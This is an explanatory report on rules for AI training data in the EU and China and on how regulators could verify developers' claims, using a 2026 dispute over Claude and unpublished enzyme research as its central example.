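# Rules on AI training data and how regulators could verify compliance

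## What would it mean to verify a claim about training data?

Training data is all the material a developer uses to set the weights of an AI model, from the first large-scale training to later fine-tuning. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that make up the finished model. Lawmakers in the European Union, China and the United States have begun to regulate this material. Some of their rules and bills require the data to be lawful, accurate or unbiased, while others require developers to disclose what they used. In either case, the regulator receives a developer's statement about its own data. Verifying that statement means giving an outsider reasons to believe it beyond the developer's word.

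### The Claude transcript dispute

A dispute from September 2026 depends on a statement of this type. On September 23 the AI company Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) explains that the system includes a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats, whose layout resembles part of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

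Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing. According to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times, the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre later told CNN, as quoted by Recul, "It is essentially the same finding."

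Anthropic replied in a statement to the Times that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system" (its name for the find) and that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Anthropic added that its molecular biology team has no access to such transcripts.

Mestre does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and concedes that he could not prove it. He thinks prior scientific knowledge and human direction probably shaped the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. In an interview carried in the Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), Mestre said he could not tell whether his unpublished results had led Claude to its answer. He also said that Claude could read parts of the team's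 Google Drive and Slack messages through extensions. Reading a file while helping a user differs from training on it, and one of the safeguards Mestre asks for is a clear separation between the two.

The overlap between the two findings is weak evidence about the training data. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme at the centre of the system, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." Two groups that search the genomes of the same viruses can find the same genes independently. Better evidence exists in Mestre's results, which are unpublished, and in Anthropic's training records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

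Even the scope of Anthropic's statement to the Times is unclear. In June 2024 the company stated that "to date" it had not used any customer or user-submitted data to train its generative models (quoted in Willison, 2024). Two years later, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure under EU law for Claude Opus 5, answers "Yes" to the question of whether the company trained on user interactions. It explains that chats may be used for training if a user sends feedback or otherwise allows it. Neither document contradicts the statement to the Times, which as reported does not specify a version of Claude. But a regulator would need to know which model a denial covers, up to what date, and whether "user transcripts" includes chats that users agreed to share.

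### How a developer trains a model

Training a model begins with collecting data. Anthropic lists its sources for Opus 5 as Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), datasets from GitHub and HuggingFace, commercially licensed material, private datasets from other third parties, and pages that its own crawler gathered between March 2024 and July 2026. It also lists user data and "acquired physical texts."

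The developer then filters what it has collected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, mentions deduplication, which removes repeated copies, and classification, which sorts material by type or quality. A page that a crawler fetched may never reach the model, so a list of what a developer collected can include material it never used. The developer then mixes the filtered data, deciding how much of each source to include, in what order, and whether to repeat any of it.

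Large-scale training, or pretraining, comes next. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model in batches. The model predicts each next token, the training program measures the error, and it then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a single step as

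(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the weights before the step, dᵢ is the batch of data, f is the training code, and sᵢ is the optimizer state, a set of running figures that the training program keeps to decide how far to move each weight. A large run repeats this step many times. Anthropic says the training data for Opus 5 includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top bracket on the EU form, and more than 1 billion images.

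In fine-tuning, which comes next, the developer continues to adjust the same weights using smaller and more selective material, such as example conversations or records of which of two answers people preferred. Synthetic data, meaning material that other AI models generate, can enter at any stage and complicates any claim about sources. Suppose a developer trains one model on user chats, has that model write practice problems, and trains a second model on the problems. Anyone claiming that the second model was or was not "trained on" the chats would have to define the phrase. This scenario is plausible, since Anthropic reports that models it has not put on the market generated some of the synthetic data for Opus 5.

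After training, the weights are the starting values plus the sum of every change that training made. Each batch slightly alters a large share of the weights, and later batches alter the same weights again. The sum alone is not enough to work out the individual changes, just as a bank balance is not enough to work out the deposits. The file of weights therefore contains no index of documents. Models do memorise some passages, and testers can sometimes extract them, but a model may also have been trained on passages it cannot recite.

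Developers can keep a record of the training data outside the model's weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that they save the training code and settings, the sequence of data batches and periodic snapshots of the weights. This record is called a training transcript. Because the developer writes and stores it, an outsider who relies on it needs some reason to think it is true.

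### Four kinds of claim

Statements about training data differ in what it would take to prove them. Most fall under one of these headings:

- **Inclusion claim:** the developer used certain data. Anthropic's statement that the corpus for Opus 5 draws on Common Crawl is an example.
- **Exclusion claim:** the developer did not use certain data. Anthropic's denial about user transcripts is an example.
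- **Property claim:** the dataset has some quality, such as being licensed, accurate or representative. Anthropic makes one when it writes that its sources for Opus 5 cover a diverse range of languages, Basque and Breton among them.
- **Exhaustiveness claim:** the declared data is all the data that the developer used. A company makes this claim when it hands a regulator a list of datasets and states that it trained on nothing else.

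Some statements about training data are too vague to verify. For example, the sentence "We conduct due diligence on the training data we use" in Anthropic's system card sets no standard that a dataset could fail.

An exclusion claim follows from an exhaustiveness claim and a search. Let D be the data that the developer used, L the data on its declared list, and X the disputed material, for instance Mestre's drafts. The argument has two premises:

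1. Everything in D is also in L (exhaustiveness).
2. Nothing in X is in L (the result of the search).

If a developer's list of training data is complete and certain material is not on the list, then the model was not trained on that material. Checking that the material is absent takes work, because the list may run to trillions of tokens and somebody must decide whether a paraphrase, a translation or a summary counts as a match, but a computer can do the searching. Searching the list cannot establish that it is complete, because the search does not cover data the developer left off.

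Many property claims also depend on the developer's list of training data being complete. "Every text in the dataset is licensed" is false if the dataset contains one unlicensed text that the list omits. A claim that the data is representative can also fail if the developer pads the list with balanced material that it never used. Inclusion claims do not require a complete list. The main difficulty is therefore establishing that the list is complete. A regulator who could do that could settle most of the other claims by examining the declared data.

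The list must also be detailed enough to search. The EU form covers public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and any other source, so a provider that completes it comes close to claiming that its list is exhaustive. But in one entry of its summary, Anthropic states, in substance, that it obtained non-public datasets from third parties covering diverse domains, which is too general to show whether a particular dissertation was included.

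### The data shown and the data used

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a catalogue of unsolved technical questions that bear on AI policy, includes the verification of training data and the related problem of proving that a developer did not use particular data. The central difficulty is that the dataset a developer shows an auditor may not be the one used to train the model. A thorough audit can confirm that the dataset is clean, but not that the model was trained on it, because the model's weights carry no label linking them to the data.

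A developer can deceive a regulator even if it trains on the data it declares. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license data to AI developers, describes a developer that trains first on a private scraped dataset and then on the trust's data. Everything this developer says about using the trust's data is true, but it omits that the weights had already been trained on the scraped dataset. A developer could also add undeclared batches during the declared training or fine-tune on undeclared material afterwards.

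Evidence that a model was trained on the declared data does not show that it was trained on nothing else. Liu and Sharma make this objection to statistical methods that look for signs that a model has recently learned particular examples. A model can show all of those signs for the declared data even if it was also trained on undeclared data, and the methods have low detection rates for such additions.

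To close the gap, a checker needs to link a dataset to a particular set of weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure by which a developer convinces a checker which data produced a given set of weights.

### What a good check must do

A useful check must accept truthful reports and catch false ones. The same computation can give slightly different numbers on different chips, so a checker who insists on an exact match may reject a truthful report. In Liu and Sharma's formulation, a checker should accept an honest run with probability 1, and should accept a run with k or more invalid steps with a probability below some small bound that depends on k.

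Cost and speed also limit verification. A checker who repeats the whole run pays for the training a second time, which no regulator could afford for every large model. Methods that avoid repeating the run can still be slow. One zero-knowledge system, which proves that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else, needs just under a second per training step for a model of 10 million weights, which Liu and Sharma consider impractical. With their own method, a training run for a model of about 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long as usual. They tested nothing larger, so how much it would slow down training of the biggest commercial models is unknown.

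A check must also protect secrets. Training data, weights and settings are valuable to competitors, and the data may contain personal information. Shavit proposes running the check on a computing cluster that both parties trust, after the developer confirms that it cannot communicate with the outside world and has no permanent storage. The person who complains may have secrets too. Mestre could not ask anyone to search Anthropic's data for his unpublished drafts without giving the searcher some form of them.

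Finally, a regulator should ask which unverified assumptions the check still depends on. Liu and Sharma assume the developer may cheat and controls the training code, data pipeline, memory and storage. But the practical version of their system also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter a disguised program that runs alongside the training and signs the record.

These requirements are hardest to meet for negative claims. A developer can prove that it trained on a document by pointing to one batch that contains it and showing that this batch changed the weights, but to prove that it didn't, it must account for every training step. Outsiders can refute a denial more easily than they can confirm it. If Claude recited a distinctive passage from Mestre's private drafts, that would be strong evidence against Anthropic's denial, but a failure to recite one would prove very little.

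Small amounts of disputed material are also harder to detect than large ones. Suppose a checker repeats each training step with a probability of one in a hundred and has no other test. The chance that k falsified steps all go undetected is 0.99 to the power k. A developer that hides a large dataset across 500 steps would therefore go undetected less than 1 percent of the time. But a dissertation of 100,000 words comes to roughly 130,000 tokens, less than one part in 70 million of a 10-trillion-token corpus, and fits easily into a single step of a large run. A developer that used it once would go undetected 99 times in 100. The checker can improve those odds by repeating more steps, but the computation required then approaches that of the original training.

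## What does the EU AI Act demand of training data, and what may the Commission check?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 August 2024, contains two sets of rules on training data. Providers of high-risk AI systems, which are used where mistakes could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, must train them on data of adequate quality. Providers of general-purpose AI models such as Claude must keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but the article on these models doesn't require that data to be accurate or representative.

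An inspector may access the datasets used to develop a high-risk system. For a general-purpose model, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can demand information and test the model, but it has said it won't check whether particular works are in the training data.

### Data quality in high-risk systems

A system counts as high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes applications such as biometric identification, recruitment and the administration of justice. It also counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that existing EU law requires an outside assessor to check before sale, as with many medical devices.

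Article 10 sets the standard for training data, validation data (which developers use to adjust a system and compare versions of it) and testing data (which they hold back to measure the finished system). Its central requirement is that the datasets be relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*).

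This wording leaves a provider considerable discretion. Records of adult patients may be representative enough for a tool that hospitals use only on adults, but not for one that they also use on children. Mislabelled records do not necessarily prove a breach, since an authority would presumably have to show that the provider could have removed them. The European standards bodies are late in delivering the technical standards that should eventually make these requirements measurable.

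Article 10, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, also requires providers to set out their assumptions about what the data measures, assess whether they have enough suitable data, and identify gaps. They must examine the data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. Article 10 therefore doesn't ban bias in general. A dataset that over-represents one newspaper's opinions would probably raise no issue unless the imbalance led to one of those harms.

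None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law numbered (EU) 2026/1744, postponed Article 10 along with the other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 10 will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to products from 2 August 2028. The lawmakers cited missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. For AI in machinery, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and these will also apply by 2 August 2028.

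If a provider first sold a high-risk system before the relevant date, Article 10 will apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Until then, the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without having to show that its training data was representative. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must comply by 2 August 2030.

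### Sensitive data for bias tests

A developer usually needs to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority to find out whether a recruitment system disadvantages that minority. EU data protection law allows companies to process data on ethnicity, health, religion and other "special categories" only in narrow circumstances. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a.

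Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data to test for bias, but the article doesn't require it. The permission took effect with the Omnibus on 27 July 2026, more than a year before the duty to examine data for bias, so that providers of high-risk systems could lawfully prepare.

An organisation may process sensitive data to correct bias only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must use safeguards such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

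Deleting sensitive data protects the people in the dataset but makes later checks harder. An authority that inspects a year after a bias test may find the provider's results and reasons for running the test, but not the sensitive data needed to repeat it.

### What providers of general-purpose models owe

Providers of general-purpose models have two duties that bear directly on training data. They must put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists these duties in points (c) and (d) of the first paragraph.

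The copyright policy must cover opt-outs in particular. EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the rightsholder has opted out by reserving that right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Providers must identify and comply with these opt-outs, including through state-of-the-art technology.

Providers must also keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights, need not keep this documentation unless the model is among the most advanced, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

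The Omnibus did not move the dates for these duties. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), they have applied since 2 August 2025, and a provider must publish its summary by the day it places the model on the EU market. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027. They may leave out information they cannot find, or could find only with disproportionate effort, if they justify the gap.

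A provider that trains a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes the summary's content. A company that modifies someone else's model, and so becomes the provider of a new one, reports only the data it added and names the original model. Readers may therefore have to consult more than one summary to learn what data a model was trained on.

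### The template, field by field

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025. It covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and every type of data, whether or not copyright protects it. Its mandatory fields do not cover documents that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

The first part identifies the provider, the model and its version, any earlier model from which it derives, and the date it reached the EU market. The provider then ticks each modality (type of content, such as text or images) in the filtered data and picks one of three size bands:

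- **Text:** less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.
- **Images:** less than 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, or more than 1 billion.
- **Audio and video, each counted separately:** less than 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million, or more than 1 million.

These bands are so wide that one provider in the middle band for text could have used 10,000 times as much as another. The provider also describes the kinds of content, the languages, and the latest date on which it collected data, and states whether it continues to train the model on new data after that date. It only has to describe national, regional or demographic characteristics if that information is readily available and relevant.

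The second part lists the sources of the data. The amount of detail depends on the type of source:

| Source | What the provider must disclose | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data under commercial licence | Whether it has any, and the modality | Licensors, titles and quantities |
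| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones that are publicly known; a general description of the others | Names of datasets that are not publicly known |
| Web pages from its own crawlers | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers; dates; kinds of site; the most-scraped domains | Other domains, and individual pages or works |
| User data | Whether it used chats with its models or data from its other services; which services; the modality | Quantities, dates and users |
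| Synthetic data | Whether it used any; the modality; the models that generated it | Quantities and the generated material |
| Anything else, such as scanned books or human-labelled data | A narrative description | Titles and quantities |

A public dataset is "large" if, in any one modality, it makes up more than 3 percent of the data the provider used from public datasets. The provider may not split a dataset to get below the threshold. At most 33 text datasets can exceed 3 percent, and a provider that took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets could leave a dataset of 300 billion tokens unnamed.

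For web pages, the provider ranks the domains it scraped by the amount of content it took from each and lists the top 10 percent by name (e.g. "example.com"). Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large company and a small one each scraped 2 million domains, the large company would list 200,000 and the small one 1,000.

This list will help big publishers more than small ones. The owner of a listed domain learns that the provider trained on something from the site, but not which articles. A specialist site with a few hundred pages may well be among the 90 percent of domains that are not listed. Its owner can ask the provider directly, and the European Commission recommends that providers answer in good faith, but they are not required to answer.

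A provider can also avoid the list, which covers only pages that the provider scraped itself or had someone scrape on its behalf. Common Crawl, the archive of web pages that Anthropic names among its sources, counts as a public dataset. A provider that obtained all its web pages from Common Crawl would name the archive, link to it and describe how the provider selected pages, but would not list any domains. Site owners could look for their site in the archive, but would not know whether the provider's filters had removed the site's pages.

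To protect trade secrets, the Commission accepts less detail about private data. It reasons that rightsholders who license their works already know about the deal. But this reasoning doesn't cover an author who suspects that an aggregator sold their book without permission.

The field for synthetic data partly addresses the loophole in which a model trained on user chats writes practice problems for a second model. If the first model is on the market, the second model's developer must name it and link to its summary, if there is one. Otherwise, the developer must describe what it knows of the first model's training data, but only as far as rightsholders or others need the description or omitting it would let the developer get around the other fields. This can help readers trace the practice problems back to the chats, although the developer decides how much description is needed.

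The third part of the form covers processing. The provider states whether it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes commitments on copyright opt-outs, and describes how it respected opt-outs before and during collection. It also describes in general terms the methods it used to remove illegal content, including child sexual abuse material. These could be methods such as keyword lists or automated classifiers. The provider may add other information in a final field.

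The form has no field for evidence, such as a log of the training run or a cryptographic fingerprint of each dataset. Several published summaries also give little detail, as a later section describes.

### Opening the datasets of high-risk systems

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, will supervise most high-risk systems. Paragraph 12 on the European Commission's *Article 74* page gives them "full access" to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets that the provider used to develop the system, as far as they need it for their task. They may inspect the data remotely through a software interface.

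Source code has more protection. The authority must give reasons for requesting it and must need it to assess whether the system meets the requirements. The authority must also have exhausted the tests and audits it can carry out with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

This order makes sense for a check on quality, because an inspector with the dataset can look for errors and count the records from each group. But to link the dataset to the finished system, the inspector would also need the training code and the training transcript. Article 74 puts the code last and does not expressly mention a transcript.

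Another problem arises when a company builds a high-risk system on someone else's model. A bank that adapts a general-purpose model to score loan applicants can hand over its own fine-tuning data, but it never had the trillions of tokens that the original developer used. Article 74 does not make clear whether those tokens count as data "used for the development" of the bank's system.

The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, officials may use the new Article 75a to enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and seal records. They may also order a company to keep data and documents. A company that refuses an inspection risks a penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily income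 or turnover for each day of delay.

These powers are for supervising AI systems, such as a chatbot or a search tool. The Commission relies on Articles 91 and 92 to investigate whether a provider has met its duties for the underlying model, including the public summary.

### Questions, evaluations and fines for general-purpose models

The Commission can begin by requesting information. Article 91, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, allows it to ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires the provider to keep "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. This wording appears broad enough to cover a full list of datasets or the log of a training run. But the provider selects and sends the material. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, and the provider remains responsible if their reply is incomplete,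 incorrect or misleading.

According to the official summary on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can also evaluate a model to assess compliance or investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through software interfaces or other technical means, including source code. An evaluation might reveal that a model can recite passages from a book its provider denies using, but it is much less likely to confirm a truthful denial, for the reasons given in the previous section. Neither article contains an express right of access to training datasets like the one in Article 74 for high-risk systems.

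The Commission can enforce both powers with fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, it may fine a provider that breaks the rules, ignores an information request, supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a careless error can lead to a fine. The provider has a right to be heard before the decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

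A fine gives a provider a reason to tell the truth, but how strong a reason depends on the chance of being caught. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. If it believed the Commission had a 1 in 100 chance of discovering an omitted dataset, the expected fine would be at most €3 million, which could well be less than the cost of a licence.

### The limit in Recital 108

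In its notice on the template, the European Commission explains that the AI Office will supervise the summaries without a "work-by-work assessment" and will not check whether a provider trained on particular content. The Commission bases this on Recital 108, part of the Act's preamble, which isn't binding in itself but guides how officials and courts read the articles. Copyright and data protection law still determine whether a provider collected and processed its data lawfully.

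The Office can still verify that a provider has filled in the form correctly. It can spot an empty field or a missing list of domains, and compare the summary with the technical documentation. It could also follow up evidence from outsiders. If a provider said it used no crawlers, but website owners produced server logs showing visits from its crawler, the Office would have good reason to question the provider. The logs would prove that the provider collected pages, but not that it trained on them.

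This would give little help to Mestre, the biologist in the Claude transcript dispute. He could complain that a summary is inaccurate, but under the notice's policy the AI Office would not search the training data for his drafts. The Commission instead points people in such disputes to mediation and to remedies under EU and national law. A later section covers proposals for a legal presumption of use, which would ease the burden of proof for rightsholders.

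Recital 108 arguably leaves room for the Office to check whether a provider's list of datasets is complete, since this would not require assessing individual works. The Office could use Article 91 to request the records of a training run and compare the datasets in them with those in the public summary. This would catch a provider whose records contradict its summary, but not one that had falsified both.

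### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and describes its approach before then as very cooperative. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. The whistleblower tool could matter a great deal for training data, because an employee who worked on a training run may know about a dataset that no outsider could detect.

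The Commission has asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, who did not name the companies. It separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluators and how they monitor their models after release. Virkkunen described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August.

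The Commission chose companies that had not published the training data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. At this stage, a company that had answered the questions and published a complete but false summary would not have been chosen on either ground. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another, and failure to answer that one can lead to a fine.

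Few staff are available for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluations just before the powers took effect. That is about one person for each company that received the copyright questions, and the unit must also evaluate frontier models for systemic risk. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council required adequate resources for the AI Office but also gave it many more AI systems to supervise.

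On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft procedural rules for its cases against those systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Commission would normally have five years to impose a fine, but six kinds of investigative step would each restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. A longer period would help if evidence of an undeclared dataset surfaced years after training. But the draft covers only AI systems and does not set the procedure for fining providers of general-purpose models under Article 101. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

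## What do China's rules demand, and what does their sampling test show?

China regulates the training data of generative AI through a short set of binding rules, in force since 15 August 2023, and longer technical standards on how to comply. The rules apply to companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the public in mainland China. They go further than the EU's duties for general-purpose models because they cover the truth and accuracy of the data as well as copyright and personal information.

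The standards also require reviewers to read at least 4,000 items of training data, of which at least 96 percent must be free of prohibited content. A sample of this size can show fairly precisely how much prohibited content a dataset contains, if the reviewers recognise it. But it is a poor way to find rare items, and it covers only the dataset the provider presents.

### Article 7 and its first draft

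Seven government bodies led by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, call them China's first binding regulation on generative AI. The main duties on training data are in Article 7, which appears in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

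The CAC had published a stricter draft in April 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The two versions compare as follows:

| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The provider is responsible for their legality | The provider must use data and base models from lawful sources |
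| Intellectual property | The data must not contain infringing content | The provider must not infringe others' rights |
| Personal information | Consent or another legal basis | The same |
| Quality | The provider must "be able to ensure" truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | The provider must take effective measures to improve them |
| Security assessment before launch | Every public service | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
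| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings, suspension, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and suspension, but no fine |

The change to the quality rule matters most for verification. Under the draft, a provider would have had to guarantee a property of its whole dataset, and one false statement among trillions of tokens could arguably have put it in breach. No developer that trains on web pages could honestly guarantee that. Under the final text, a provider can comply by showing that it filtered and checked its data and that this improved the data. An inspector can examine those efforts but learns less from them about the data that remain.

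The change looks like a concession to the industry. *Comparative Analysis of China's New Generative AI Regulations*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, finds that the final text is more lenient toward immature services and places more emphasis on supporting the industry. It cites Article 3, which gives development and security equal importance.

### Filing and inspection

A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, explains what the assessment should contain in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. The provider assesses its training data, its model's answers and its safety measures, and submits the assessment report when it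 files its algorithm.

The report gives a separate result for each requirement: "conforms," "does not conform" or "not applicable." A provider that fails a requirement must explain why and describe how it plans to comply, or prove that a different measure is equally safe. The overall result is then that the provider partially meets the requirements. TC260-003 does not state whether the authorities will accept a filing with that result.

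The authorities can also inspect a service after launch. Article 19 of the Measures requires the provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give inspectors whatever technical and data support they need. This duty looks broad enough to include access to the dataset itself, although the article doesn't explicitly require it. Inspectors must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

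The draft listed data quality among the things a provider must describe on request, but the final article does not mention it. Like the EU's information requests, Article 19 relies heavily on what the provider chooses to disclose.

### From one technical document to two standards

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and China's standards administration issued two national standards that took effect on 1 November 2025. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654, 2025) develops TC260-003 into a standard for the whole service. *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652, 2025) covers training data in more detail.

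The "T" in "GB/T" means that both standards are recommended, so they do not bind companies by themselves. But GB/T 45654 states that it supports the filing system, so a company that ignores it may have trouble when it files.

Both standards refer to "illegal and unhealthy" information, a category that covers 29 risks in four groups:

- **Breaches of "socialist core values":** calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, pornography, and false and harmful information, among others.
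- **Discrimination:** by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or anything else.
- **Commercial violations:** including infringement of intellectual property and disclosure of trade secrets.
- **Violations of other people's rights:** including privacy and reputation.

Two further risks, seriously inaccurate content and unhelpful content, concern sensitive uses such as medical advice.

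Under GB/T 45654, a provider must test a random sample from each source before collecting data from it. A source can be a website domain, a supplier or an open-source dataset. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the provider must not collect from that source. It must test again after collection and exclude the source from training if the share is still above 5 percent.

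The standard sets no sample size for these source tests, and small samples are unreliable. If 8 percent of a website's pages are prohibited and the provider tests 100 pages, it would find five or fewer, and accept the site, about 18 percent of the time. An assessor who later checks compliance reads at least 10 percent of the provider's test records but need not retest the sources.

Even if its sources pass the source test, the provider must filter all its training data for illegal and unhealthy information, using methods such as keywords, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) and human spot checks.

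The requirements on truth and diversity are looser. SAMR's data standard requires providers to assess the authenticity of their data, and assessors check that they did, but the standard sets no pass mark. For diversity, each type of data must come from at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1 percent of that type. If every domain counted as a source, as in GB/T 45654, a provider could take its text in any one language from at most 100 websites. Assessors presumably group websites together, since no large model could otherwise comply.

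Providers that use foreign data must also combine them with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data in the same training batch. Neither standard defines the proportion.

GB/T 45654 drops some provisions of the earlier TC260-003. TC260-003 recommended that providers publish a summary of the parts of their data that involve intellectual property, and answer outsiders' questions about what they had used. It also required a company building on another firm's model to choose one filed with the authorities. The new standard keeps a complaints channel for intellectual property, but rightsholders have less information to base a complaint on.

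### Who draws and judges the sample

The filtered data must then pass two sampling tests. In the manual test, people examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. In the automated test, software examines at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable. These figures appear in TC260-003 and in both 2025 standards.

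TC260 asked for a sample of 4,000 items from the whole dataset. GB/T 45654 calls for 4,000 of each type, such as text, images, audio and video, so that a large amount of clean text cannot mask bad images. However, its test is in an appendix marked "for reference." GB/T 45652 includes the test in its main text but calls for 4,000 items from all the training data together.

TC260-003 allows the provider to draw and judge both samples itself or hire an outside agency to carry out the assessment. An in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment. The legal representative may sign in two of these roles. The 2025 standards are written for both providers and outside assessors, but do not require providers to hire them.

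The signatures make particular people answerable for a false report, which may well discourage some from signing one. But an official who receives the report learns only that the company says it examined 4,000 items and found, for example, 97 percent acceptable.

### What 4,000 items can measure

Suppose that a provider draws the sample honestly and its reviewers make no mistakes. If a share p of the dataset is prohibited and the sample contains n items, the share of prohibited items in the sample will fall within

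1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p about 95 percent of the time. For n = 4,000, this margin is 0.43 percentage points when 2 percent of the dataset is prohibited, and 0.61 points when 4 percent is.

The size of the dataset hardly affects the margin of error. A random sample of 4,000 is about as precise for a billion items as for a million.

The manual test allows at most 160 prohibited items out of 4,000. The chance of passing therefore falls sharply around 4 percent:

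| Prohibited share of the dataset | Chance of passing the manual test |
|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | More than 99.9 percent |
| 3.5 percent | 96 percent |
| 4 percent | 52 percent |
| 4.5 percent | 7 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.2 percent |

A dataset with 2.5 percent prohibited items, or 25 million in a billion, now almost always passes the manual test. With a 98 percent pass mark, it would pass only about 2 percent of the time.

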